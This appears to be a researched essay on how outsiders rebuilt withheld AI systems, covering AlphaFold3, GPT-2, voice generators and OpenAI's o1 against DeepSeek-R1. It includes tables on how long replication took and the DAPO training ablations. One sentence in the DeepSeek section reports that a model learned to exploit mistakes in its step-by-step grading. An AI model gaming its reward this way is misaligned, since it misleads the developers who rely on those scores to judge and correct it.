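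He and nine colleagues protested in an open letter to *Nature*, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* (Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues). They predicted that turning the pseudocode into working code of similar performance would take "months of effort", and doubted that anyone could fully validate a rebuilt version while access to the original was so limited. More than 1,000 people had signed the letter by the end of May.

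DeepMind promised to release AlphaFold3 for academic use within six months. It published the code on 11 November 2024, according to a mailing-list notice, *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* (Goddard, 2024). *Addendum* (Abramson et al., 2024), dated 27 November, specifies that this was inference code, which runs a trained model. The licence excluded commercial use, and scientists had to apply for the weights.

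### Was biosecurity the reason?

In a statement to Retraction Watch, Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor in chief, defended publishing AlphaFold3 without its code. She said that the journal considers many factors when deciding on access to data and code, "including the potential implications for biosecurity", and that in such cases it works with authors on alternatives such as pseudocode (*Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*, 2024). She was describing the journal's general practice and didn't say that AlphaFold3's code was dangerous. According to GEN, *Nature*'s editors gave a different reason in an editorial. They wanted companies to submit their work because, they said, most of the world's research is now privately funded and never appears in peer-reviewed journals.

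On the day of the launch, DeepMind published its own biosecurity assessment, *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, in which Griffin, Howard and colleagues (2024) concluded that the system could be safely released. After consulting more than 50 experts, they found no material increase in risk over structure-prediction tools that were already available. They also noted that AlphaFold3 predicts structures and can't design new proteins. The assessment accompanied a launch through a website, where DeepMind planned to try out some screening of requests, so it doesn't quite show that the weights would be safe to give to anyone. But DeepMind soon promised the weights to academics too.

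DeepMind was more open about its commercial motive. Pushmeet Kohli, its head of AI science, told *Nature* that the company had to balance scientists' access against its parent company's wish to pursue drug discovery through Isomorphic Labs. Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, which reprints part of a *Nature* news story, also says DeepMind at first defended the website as a balance between access and commercial interests.

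AlphaFold3 is therefore best treated as a case of code withheld for commercial reasons. If the code had been dangerous, withholding it while publishing detailed pseudocode would have been a weak safeguard, since the open letter estimated that skilled readers could turn the pseudocode into a working system within months.

### The rebuilt versions

That estimate was about right. Understanding AI reports that within months Chai Discovery and ByteDance had released models that followed the training details in the paper. Chai Discovery's model, Chai-1, came out in September 2024, two months before DeepMind released any code. An MIT laboratory released Boltz-1 under an open licence in November. Its successor, Boltz-2, followed in June 2025, and several scientists praised it to Understanding AI.

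OpenFold took much longer. AlQuraishi's group had begun work from the pseudocode by June 2024 but released a preview of its version, OpenFold3, only on 28 October 2025. By then DeepMind's inference code had been public for almost a year, and Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* reports that the team dissected it, so OpenFold3 isn't an example of rebuilding without code.

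| Rebuilt version | Original | First release | Time since the original's announcement | What DeepMind had disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoseTTAFold | AlphaFold2 | June 2021 | About 6 months | A talk and a short abstract |
| OpenFold | AlphaFold2 | June 2022 | About 18 months | For the last 11 months, a full paper, inference code and weights |
| Chai-1 | AlphaFold3 | September 2024 | 4 months | A full paper with pseudocode |
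| Boltz-1 | AlphaFold3 | November 2024 | 6 months | The same, with inference code released that month |
| OpenFold3 (preview) | AlphaFold3 | October 2025 | 17 months | A full paper with pseudocode and, for the last 11 months, inference code |

The two OpenFold projects were slower partly because they set out to publish everything needed to retrain the systems, including the data. Understanding AI describes the AlphaFold3 models that were built faster as partial replications.

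None of the AlphaFold3 teams seems to have matched the original exactly. Stephanie Wankowicz, the open letter's first author, told Science News that other groups had "gotten close, but not super precise". She gave no figures, and her remark covers several models at once. AlphaFold3 performs many tasks, so a single score can't show whether another model matches it. AlQuraishi pointed out that a model may match it on one type of molecule and do worse on another.

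Data was again a large part of the cost. DeepMind had trained AlphaFold3 on experimental structures, tens of millions of AlphaFold2's most confident predictions, and many more alignments than before. AlQuraishi's team had to generate its own predictions and alignments, about a hundred times as much data as for its first project. OpenFold's business development manager estimated that the project had used about $17 million of donated computing, and AlQuraishi put the cost of creating the dataset at about $15 million. Having DeepMind's inference code would have saved the team little of that money. Still, Chai Discovery released a model in four months, so the need for data didn't delay every team for long.

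DeepMind's commercial restrictions helped OpenFold attract funding. Drug companies couldn't use AlphaFold3 and didn't want to depend on Google, so they supported OpenFold in return for early access and a say in its priorities. This was cheaper for them than licensing a commercial model because the cost was split among 37 contributors. A dangerous result would be unlikely to attract open funding of this kind, which is a reason to expect its reconstruction to take longer than AlphaFold3's.

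### What the paper gave that the talk did not

Baker's group learned from the talk which parts AlphaFold2 had. The AlphaFold3 paper described not only that model's parts but also their sizes, how they connect and how to train them. For example, the main block of the network repeats 48 times. Training proceeds in three stages, on pieces of 384, 640 and then 768 tokens, where a token is roughly one amino acid or one atom of a small molecule. Baker's group had to choose the equivalent settings itself, within the limits of its computers.

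AlphaFold3 produces structures by diffusion, starting from atoms in random positions and repeatedly removing the noise. Abramson and colleagues also reported that models of this type tend to predict ordered structure in parts of a protein that have none. DeepMind greatly reduced the problem by distillation, adding predictions from an earlier AlphaFold model to the training data. Those predictions show shapeless regions as long loose loops, which AlphaFold3 learned to imitate.

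Training was also difficult because some of the system's abilities peaked early and then declined while others were still improving. The developers changed how often the network saw each type of data, and chose the final version by a weighted average of many scores. A team that didn't know this might have seen a sound design fail and abandoned it, which is the false failure described in the worked example. Each such failure would have taken a long training run.

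AlQuraishi found AlphaFold3 more "finicky" to train than AlphaFold2 because improving its performance on one type of molecule often worsened its performance on another.

The paper also showed what readers could leave out. DeepMind had presented the equivariant component as one of AlphaFold2's advances, and Baker's group built equivariant layers into the main body of RoseTTAFold. Three and a half years later, Abramson and colleagues reported that removing most of the complexity from the part of AlphaFold2 that produced the coordinates had only a modest effect on accuracy. AlphaFold3 has no equivariant processing. A list of a system's features doesn't show which ones matter, so a team working from a talk may spend months on a component it doesn't need.

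The paper was not the only reason that Chai-1 took four months and RoseTTAFold took six. By 2024, outsiders had AlphaFold2's code and weights, OpenFold's training code and a large public collection of alignments. These were useful starting points because AlphaFold3 kept the same overall plan as AlphaFold2, and outsiders could use AlphaFold2's weights to generate much of the extra training data. Baker's group had none of this in December 2020. Some of the later teams were also companies that could buy computing power. But AlphaFold3 was harder to copy. The two cases differ in too many ways to show how many months the pseudocode saved. Turning it into working code still took specialists in 2024, although Muthupandiyan and colleagues have since tested how much of such work coding agents can do.

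Woody Sherman, who chairs OpenFold's executive committee, told Science News that AlphaFold3's creators used subtle tricks that appear in neither the code nor the paper's supplement, including technical settings for parts of the calculation. He said his team did its best to replicate the system, but some differences remain.

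## What happened when text and voice generators were withheld for fear of misuse?

Unlike DeepMind with AlphaFold3, OpenAI cited fear of misuse when it withheld most of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019. Students began rebuilding it within weeks.

GPT-2 writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI trained it on the text of 8 million web pages, a collection it called WebText. The largest of its four versions has 1.5 billion parameters (also called weights).

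### The staged release

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described the company's concern that people could use its model for misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI published a technical paper, code for generating text, and the smallest version of the model, which had 124 million parameters. It withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the three larger versions.

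The company knew that some researchers had the skills to rebuild GPT-2. It said only that its strategy would limit who might do so at first and give people more time to discuss the consequences.

In May, OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter version and gave selected research partners access to the larger ones. It also published a large set of texts written by all four versions and a sample of WebText, so that others could study how to tell the generated texts from the WebText sample. The 774-million-parameter version followed in August. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) dates the release of the largest version to 5 November, almost nine months after OpenAI announced it.

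### Leahy's attempt

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, was probably the first person to announce publicly that he had copied the largest version of GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) says he had taught himself machine learning and had never used this type of network or the Google chips on which he trained it. He estimated that the project took 200 hours, mostly in April and May, and cost him €600 to €800. Google provided the computing power, the most expensive part, for free through a programme for researchers. For about a week, Leahy had a model that he believed was more powerful than OpenAI's.

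Many of his difficulties had nothing to do with what OpenAI had withheld. According to Google's documentation, he could combine several chips by listing them. When his program crashed, he spent hours looking for his own mistake before discovering that nobody had written that feature. He ran into more faults when he moved from a single chip to a large cluster.

He also had to guess at details OpenAI had left out. He didn't know how the company had varied the learning rate during training, or how it had used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network while it learns. The paper didn't explain how to join separate documents into training sequences. He thought OpenAI had used a procedure called Adam to adjust the weights, but it didn't fit into the available memory, so he substituted one that needed less.

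On 6 June, Leahy announced that he would publish his model on 1 July unless somebody persuaded him not to. He thought then that his reconstruction had succeeded. A week later, in *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model*, he reported that his tests had been faulty, partly because he had let training text leak into the test data. OpenAI had helped him measure the model properly.

The measure was perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. For a text of N words, it is

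exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th word before seeing it. A model that always hesitated between 20 equally likely words would have a perplexity of 20, so lower is better.

| Test text | GPT-2 | Leahy's model | Best result before GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 (encyclopedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 | 39.14 |
| LAMBADA (last words of story passages) | 8.63 | 109.47 | 99 |
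| Penn Treebank (newspaper text) | 36.51 | 202.29 | 46.54 |

The first two columns of scores are Leahy's, and the last comes from OpenAI's announcement. His model did worse than the records that GPT-2 had broken. He doubted that it was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which had a twelfth as many parameters and was already available for anyone to download.

Leahy had the general method, the network design and enough computing power, but still fell far short. He blamed his training setup and hyperparameters, and believed he had found the faults and could easily fix them. If he was right, bad settings had caused a false failure, as in the worked example.

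Leahy decided not to release the model and explained why in *The Hacker Learns to Trust*. An hour's conversation with three OpenAI researchers had not convinced him, but he changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from AI. Leahy came to think that somebody would eventually build something truly dangerous, and that researchers should be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns before then. He later called his decision mostly symbolic because the model was so weak, although he thought someone might save computing time by using it as a starting point for a better one.

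### OpenGPT-2

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, the Brown University students, published a full-sized copy of OpenAI's model in August 2019, about six months after OpenAI's announcement and more than two months before OpenAI released the original. According to WIRED, they published it two days after OpenAI's August report.

In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues say that the two students had never worked on language modelling before. They estimate that one training run would cost about $50,000 at cloud-computing prices, but Google again provided the computing for free. They wanted to show that OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being hard to replicate, and that the model wasn't hard to replicate.

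Unlike Leahy, Gokaslan and Cohen could use the code for Grover, a language model of similar design that writes and detects fake news. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had presented Grover in May and had also withheld its largest version at first.

| What OpenAI had not released | What Gokaslan and Cohen used instead | How close they came |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Grover's code, altered to train the model as GPT-2 was trained | They never saw the original |
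| Full training settings | Grover's hyperparameters, with no substantial changes | Unknown |
| The web pages in WebText | Pages linked from Reddit, chosen by roughly the rule in OpenAI's paper | Similar in kind, but not the same pages |
| Rules for cleaning the text | Their own guesses | Different in at least two respects |
| Weights of the largest model | Weights from their own training run | Similar perplexity on most test texts |

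The cleaning rules took the most guesswork. OpenAI had said it collected pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three "karma", or net votes, but it had said little about how it cleaned them. Gokaslan and Cohen kept only English text and removed Wikipedia pages, because many tests draw on Wikipedia. They also deleted near-duplicates and any document shorter than 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), since the shortest documents tended to be less coherent.

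OpenAI had published the encoder, which splits text into tokens, with its smaller models, and the students used it unchanged. The sample of WebText came out only after Gokaslan and Cohen had finished their own dataset. It contained 260,000 documents, all between 40 and 1,024 tokens long, which showed them that their minimum length was too high and that OpenAI's sample had a maximum where they had none. They also tried several times to ask GPT-2's developers about the model and its evaluation. OpenAI told WIRED that the researcher the students had written to gets a lot of email.

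These differences don't seem to have affected the result much. Gokaslan and colleagues reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told WIRED that their model seemed slightly weaker based on their figures, but that nobody had yet had time to test it properly.

Leahy and the Brown students both had to guess at the data, and both had ample computing power. The clearest difference is that the students started from settings that already worked on a similar model. It probably isn't the only one, because Leahy made other changes to the training data and worked alone, while the students published with two other Brown researchers. But the comparison suggests that withholding the settings protected GPT-2 better than withholding the data did, and only until another group published settings that worked. That group was studying how to detect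 fake news, and its research supplied the code for the first public copy.

### How much was OpenAI withholding by August?

In August, OpenAI said it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had released a full-size model. The chipmaker NVIDIA had also trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. Withholding GPT-2 therefore delayed capable laboratories by less than six months. The public waited longer because those laboratories chose not to release their models, and OpenAI cited this restraint as evidence that coordination was possible.

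There may be fewer real copies of GPT-2 than reported. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) say in OpenAI's report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, that students in Munich and at Brown "replicated GPT-2", but Leahy's own figures show that the Munich model didn't match it. OpenAI published no scores for the other groups' models.

Even so, a propagandist would have gained little from the largest model by the time the students released their copy, OpenGPT-2. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of texts by three versions of GPT-2. OpenAI reported in November that the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI had released the 774-million version in August, two days before OpenGPT-2 appeared, so most of the measured gain in credibility was already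 available to the public. Gokaslan and Cohen likewise concluded from earlier Cornell results that their copy wouldn't be significantly more dangerous than what was already public.

### What OpenAI did with the time

OpenAI defends the delay by citing the research that it and its partners did in those nine months. Besides the Cornell surveys, this included work by the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, which trained GPT-2 further on extremist writings and found that it could produce consistent propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI also watched websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It found people discussing misuse, but Solaiman and colleagues say these people showed little technical understanding and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The researchers found no sign that anyone had written code for misuse.

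They attributed the discussion to press coverage of the original announcement. So OpenAI's warning had brought the model to the attention of some people who wanted to misuse it, though apparently none of them were able to. The report acknowledges that the monitoring couldn't detect private work by governments or sophisticated criminals. The monitoring also can't show that the delay prevented any misuse, because OpenAI found no strong evidence that even the versions it had released were misused.

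Detecting GPT-2's writing was harder than OpenAI had hoped. Its first simple detector distinguished that writing from human text with 88 per cent accuracy for the smallest version of GPT-2 but only 74 per cent for the largest, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. By November, a better detector was about 95 per cent accurate on the largest version. OpenAI still considered this too low for a detector used alone. It had estimated in August that a practical detector would need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate.

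If 100 of 10,000 articles are machine-written and a detector correctly classifies 95 per cent of each kind, it catches 95 of the machine-written articles but also wrongly flags 495 human-written ones. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, it would wrongly flag about 10.

During the extra months, researchers therefore learned how hard detection was, but they didn't develop a reliable defence. In the earlier DNA-screening case, companies had a fix to install before the research was published, but OpenAI had no equivalent. It recommended combining detectors with human judgment and other clues, such as how many accounts share an internet address. People could have started on those measures without the delay, though the research showed which approaches were inadequate.

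Cohen argued that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), he said that models like GPT-2 were the best tools for identifying their own output. The Grover team had found this for its own model. OpenAI's results partly contradict it, because its best detector used RoBERTa, a Facebook model that doesn't generate text in the ordinary way, and outperformed a GPT-2 of the same size at this task. OpenAI had also given outsiders enough text from the withheld models to train a detector.

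But the RoBERTa result supports Cohen's broader case for openness. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023) reports that OpenWebText, the students' substitute for WebText, helped make RoBERTa possible. OpenAI's best detector, which was RoBERTa-based, therefore relied partly on the students' reconstruction of data that OpenAI had withheld.

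Other critics saw little danger. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an essay in The Gradient, compared GPT-2 to Photoshop and predicted that people would learn to distrust text as they had learned to distrust photographs. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, objected that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. Neither argument shows how many months of delay would be worthwhile. People need time to learn to distrust text, which is a reason for a staged release if the public hears about the technology while that release is under way.

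Many of those who praised OpenAI's decision valued it as practice for later models. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, to which OpenAI belonged, called it a useful experiment. Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release achieved little in this case because others could replicate the work so easily, but that it might set a useful precedent. Solaiman and colleagues similarly wrote in OpenAI's own report that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy, since the company had described the model and released a smaller one, and motivated people could replicate the rest.

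Following the precedent also requires a developer to keep control of the weights between stages. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service in 2022 and planned to release the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

### What nobody has recovered by 2026

OpenAI has still not published WebText. Gokaslan told Brown University that this is why his and Cohen's substitute became a standard. The substitute was the most downloaded of about 20,000 datasets on the model-sharing site Hugging Face between February and April 2023, peaking at about 1.2 million downloads in one month.

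Training a copy has since become very cheap, at least for the smallest version. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes a program of about 4,000 lines by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that trains a model of that size on eight graphics processors. The $20 can't be compared directly with the $50,000 that Gokaslan and Cohen estimated, because their model was twelve times as large.

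A cheap copy may still perform worse than the original. In *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?* (2026), Giles Thomas, a programmer who trains small language models at home and on rented machines, compares his own with OpenAI's smallest GPT-2. He reports that a few of his models predicted unfamiliar web text better than OpenAI's did. He then trained all of them further on examples of instructions and good answers, and had a newer AI model mark their responses to instructions they had not seen. OpenAI's model did better than every one of his of similar size, even though it had fewer parameters, about 124 million compared with his 163 million.

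Thomas later found a bug in this evaluation. Fixing it changed the ranking of his own models but left OpenAI's ahead. He suspected WebText might be better than his data, but thought it more likely that OpenAI had trained for much longer than he had. OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough for him to check either explanation directly.

Gokaslan and Cohen based their claim to have matched GPT-2 on perplexity. If models with similar perplexity can differ this much after further training, OpenGPT-2 may have fallen short of the original in ways nobody measured in 2019. That would matter to a misuser who planned to adapt the model, as the Middlebury researchers did with propaganda. But anyone has been able to download OpenAI's version since November 2019, so any such gap no longer protects against misuse.

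### Voice generators

Companies have also withheld speech synthesizers that imitate a particular person's voice. Microsoft published descriptions of VALL-E and E2 TTS, and Meta of Voicebox, but neither company released the models, and both cited the risk of misuse. Outsiders again worked from the papers. The developers of F5-TTS, a synthesizer that anyone can download, also built and released their own version of E2 TTS.

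OpenAI feared that GPT-2 would be used for disinformation campaigns, which need a great many passable articles. A fraudster with a voice generator, however, may need only one short recording that convinces one frightened relative over a poor telephone line. A copy of a withheld voice generator could be good enough for that even if it scores well below the original in laboratory tests. Withholding the generator therefore delays such fraud only until the first adequate copy appears, which may be well before anyone matches the original.

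## Which undisclosed details slowed the copying of reasoning models?

OpenAI disclosed much less about o1, a language model it announced in September 2024, than it had about GPT-2. It explained only one of its omissions, and its reasons didn't include fear that people would copy the model to misuse it. About four months later DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, published a model that performed about as well. DeepSeek's account of its training also had gaps, and a third group measured how much each of its own fixes for those gaps helped.

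### What OpenAI said about o1

OpenAI's o1 writes a long chain of thought before it answers a question, working through the problem, checking its work and sometimes starting again. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) attributes this ability to large-scale reinforcement learning, which scores a model's many attempts at a task and makes the successful behaviour more likely.

Two graphs in the announcement showed o1's accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-question test for strong high-school students. Accuracy rose steadily as OpenAI used more computing power to train the model, and also as the model used more to think about each question. On the 2024 papers, o1 averaged 74 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o.

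Rivals knew what OpenAI had achieved, how it had measured the results and what general approach it had used. They also had a few complete chains of thought that OpenAI published as examples. OpenAI did not disclose the learning algorithm, the training problems, the size of the model or the rule for scoring attempts.

OpenAI also hid o1's chains of thought from users, who saw only a model-generated summary. The company wanted to be able to monitor the chains for signs of manipulation, which meant leaving them uncensored, and it didn't want to show uncensored text to the public. It also cited user experience and "competitive advantage".

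### Tree search and marks for each step

Reinforcement learning on chains of thought could refer to many methods. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, the page for a podcast interview, described o1 as combining language models with the kind of learning behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. AlphaGo had combined learning with tree search, in which a program explores many branching continuations and uses a second network to estimate which are promising. A natural guess was that o1 used the same combination to search over lines of reasoning. Other readers of the announcement thought that o1 did all its searching inside a single chain of thought.

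Another candidate was the process reward model, a second model that scores each step of a solution. This guess was also reasonable, because Lightman, one of the o1 researchers on the podcast, had published on such models, and OpenAI had mentioned in its announcement a "learned scoring function" that picked the best of 1,000 answers.

DeepSeek tried tree search and process rewards but gave up on both. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the company's technical report, explains why. Tree search works in board games because each position allows a limited number of moves, but a language model can continue a text in vastly more ways. When the developers capped the number of branches, the search tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. They also found it hard to train a network to judge unfinished answers. With process rewards, they struggled to define a reasoning step and to tell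 whether one was correct, and the model learned to exploit mistakes in the grading.

The report says these failures don't prove either approach is unworkable, and OpenAI has not said whether it used them. But a rival that started from the AlphaGo comparison could have spent months on techniques it turned out not to need.

### The method DeepSeek published

DeepSeek started from its existing language model, V3-Base, and gave it problems whose answers a computer could check. For mathematics, a program compared the model's final answer with the correct one. For coding, a program ran the model's code on test cases. The model earned one reward for a correct result and another for using the required format. DeepSeek did not score the reasoning itself.

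*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version published in *Nature*, reports that this raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. During training, the model began to write longer chains of reasoning and go back over its own work, although nobody had shown it examples of either. DeepSeek called this model R1-Zero. Its chains were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added more training stages to produce the final model, R1.

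R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME 2024, which DeepSeek compared with the 79.2 per cent OpenAI reported for a December version of o1. The two models also scored similarly on several other tests, though o1 did better on some, including graduate-level science questions. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that training R1 cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model.

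The simple method doesn't work on every model. DeepSeek first tried it on general-purpose models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. As their answers grew longer, these models began to repeat themselves. The method worked when DeepSeek moved to models with 32 billion parameters or more. A rival who tested the right idea on a small model to save money could easily have dropped it, as in the false failure described in the earlier worked example.

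What a model already knows seems to matter as well as its size. In another experiment in the same report, a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics did improve, from 7.9 per cent for its conventionally trained version to 22.3 per cent.

### Distillation as a substitute for the method

Someone who can use the original model may be able to copy its abilities without knowing the reward rule or learning algorithm used to train it. In distillation, the copier collects many of the original model's answers and trains another model, the student, to write similar text.

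DeepSeek compared two ways of training Qwen2.5-32B, a public model with 32 billion parameters. It trained one copy by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. It trained another, without reinforcement learning, on about 800,000 examples it had assembled while developing R1. About three-quarters of these examples contained reasoning.

| Training of the 32-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 | Graduate-level science questions | Programming problems |
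|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The distilled model did much better on all three tests. DeepSeek's report concludes that distillation is cheaper and more effective for small models, but that going beyond human intelligence may still take more powerful base models and more reinforcement learning.

Distillation of this kind requires access to the teacher's reasoning. If the teacher outputs only a final answer, such as 204, the student has no intermediate steps to imitate. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison interpreted OpenAI's phrase "competitive advantage" to mean that the company wanted to stop other developers from training on reasoning it had paid to produce.

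Hiding o1's reasoning chains couldn't stop a rival from training a model that learned to produce its own, as R1-Zero did. DeepSeek also released R1's weights, so anyone could run that model and collect its reasoning. Hiding the chains therefore protected OpenAI for about four months against copiers who would accept R1's level of performance.

### Did DeepSeek use OpenAI's outputs?

Soon after R1 appeared, OpenAI told the Financial Times it had proof that DeepSeek had distilled its models, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said in a television interview that there was "substantial evidence" of this, but Fortune (2025) noted that he gave no details. AP News' *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* (2025) reported that neither he nor OpenAI had disclosed specific evidence.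 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, credited DeepSeek's success to new ideas built on other people's published work.

During the peer review of its *Nature* paper, DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the base model had learned from the web, where some pages contain a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. According to its report, the company didn't deliberately add such text in the final phase of training the base model.

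The denial covers less than the accusation. Training on OpenAI's ordinary answers could improve a model even without access to o1's reasoning, and DeepSeek concedes that its base model may have gained some knowledge this way. But many developers train on web data, so that knowledge would not explain why DeepSeek caught up with o1 before most of them.

The experiment with the mathematical model gives some support to DeepSeek's account. Its base model came out in August 2024, a month before o1, so it can't have learned from o1's chains. After reinforcement learning, it scored 18.1 per cent on the 2025 AIME, compared with 4.6 for the conventionally trained version. The base model can't have memorized the questions, which didn't exist when it was released. This is evidence that the method can produce reasoning without o1's help, though at a level far below R1's.

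Outsiders can't check what data DeepSeek trained R1 on, because the company hasn't published it. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a critique of the *Nature* paper, calls on journals and others to require structured documentation of data. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who refereed the *Nature* paper, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure R1 hadn't trained on OpenAI's examples. But he thought other laboratories' replication attempts suggested that the published recipe was good enough without those examples. Huan Sun of Ohio State University found DeepSeek's rebuttal as convincing as one could expect in a publication.

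Replications can show that a recipe is sufficient, but not that DeepSeek followed it and did nothing else. Sufficiency matters more for estimating how long a withheld method stays secret, because it means that rivals could have reached o1's level without access to o1, whether or not DeepSeek did so.

### Rebuilding R1's training

DeepSeek released R1's weights, but other groups that tried to repeat its reinforcement learning got worse results. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that DeepSeek's report had left out critical training details. The team, mainly from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, used Qwen2.5-32B, the same public model DeepSeek had used in its own experiment. They aimed to match DeepSeek's 47 points on AIME 2024, but their first attempt scored 30.

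They knew the name of the algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers had published in 2024. GRPO has the model answer the same question several times and compares the answers with one another. If answer i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model answers a question four times and only the first answer is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If three of the four had been right, each right answer would have got 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. GRPO thus gives more weight to each answer with the rarer outcome. It also doesn't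 need the second large network that an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), uses to estimate how well an answer is going.

GRPO also limits how far the model can move before it produces new answers. For each token, it computes the ratio ρ of the token's new probability to its old one, and counts the contribution as

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A),

where "clip" means that any value outside the range is replaced by the nearest end of it. With ε = 0.2, the usual setting, a token in a good answer earns no further credit once its probability has risen by 20 per cent.

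Yu and colleagues then made five changes, keeping each one as they added the next.

| Version | AIME 2024 score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Basic GRPO | 30 | |
| + Overlong filtering | 36 | 6 |
| + Clip-higher | 38 | 2 |
| + Soft overlong punishment | 41 | 3 |
| + Token-level loss | 42 | 1 |
| + Dynamic sampling | 50 | 8 |

The team used **overlong filtering**, which excludes answers from the training signal if they were cut off for exceeding the length limit developers set. By default, a truncated answer counts as wrong even if its reasoning was sound but unfinished, so the model gets misleading feedback about its reasoning.

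**Clip-higher.** The usual limit on changes in probability affects rare tokens most. A token with a probability of 0.9 can rise almost to certainty, but one at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. The model therefore had little chance to develop unusual lines of reasoning, and its answers to a given question soon became nearly identical. The team raised the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28 and left the lower one alone. The effect compounds over repeated rounds. A token that starts at 0.01 and rises as far as allowed each round needs about 22 rounds to reach 0.5 under the old limit, and 16 under the new one.

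**Soft overlong punishment.** The team still wanted to discourage rambling, so it penalized answers longer than 16,384 tokens. The penalty rises linearly from zero at that length to one point at 20,480 tokens.

**Token-level loss.** The original algorithm averages the loss over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers. Each answer counts equally, so a token in a 9,000-token answer has a ninth of the influence of one in a 1,000-token answer. This weakens learning from good long chains of reasoning and barely penalizes long stretches of gibberish. The team instead gave every token equal weight.

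The team used **dynamic sampling**, which discards questions whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full. For such a question, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. As a model improves, it gets more questions completely right, so without dynamic sampling a growing share of each batch is wasted.

The team had the right algorithm from the start and needed no new theory of reasoning. Its first attempt scored 17 points below DeepSeek because of how it handled long answers, limits and averages. Researchers had already found that earlier reinforcement learning was similarly sensitive to implementation details.

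### How reliable are the individual gains?

The table reports an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes components one at a time to measure what each contributes. But a component's measured contribution can depend on when it is added. Dynamic sampling was added last and gained 8 points on top of the other four changes. Yu and colleagues didn't report what it would gain alone or the effect of removing one of the earlier changes. In a separate comparison on a simpler version, they found that dynamic sampling reached the same performance in less time, so some of its value may be speed.

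Chance could explain the smaller gains. The model attempted each of the 30 questions in AIME 2024 32 times. With 960 attempts, the random error in a score has a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points, and the error in the difference between two scores at most 2.3. Gains of 1 or 2 points are within that range, while gains of 6 and 8 are probably too large to come from random variation in the model's answers. This calculation leaves out variation between training runs. Yu and colleagues warn that even small changes in data or settings can grow into large differences during reinforcement learning, but their table gives only one score for each version. They kept the token-level loss mainly because it made training more stable.

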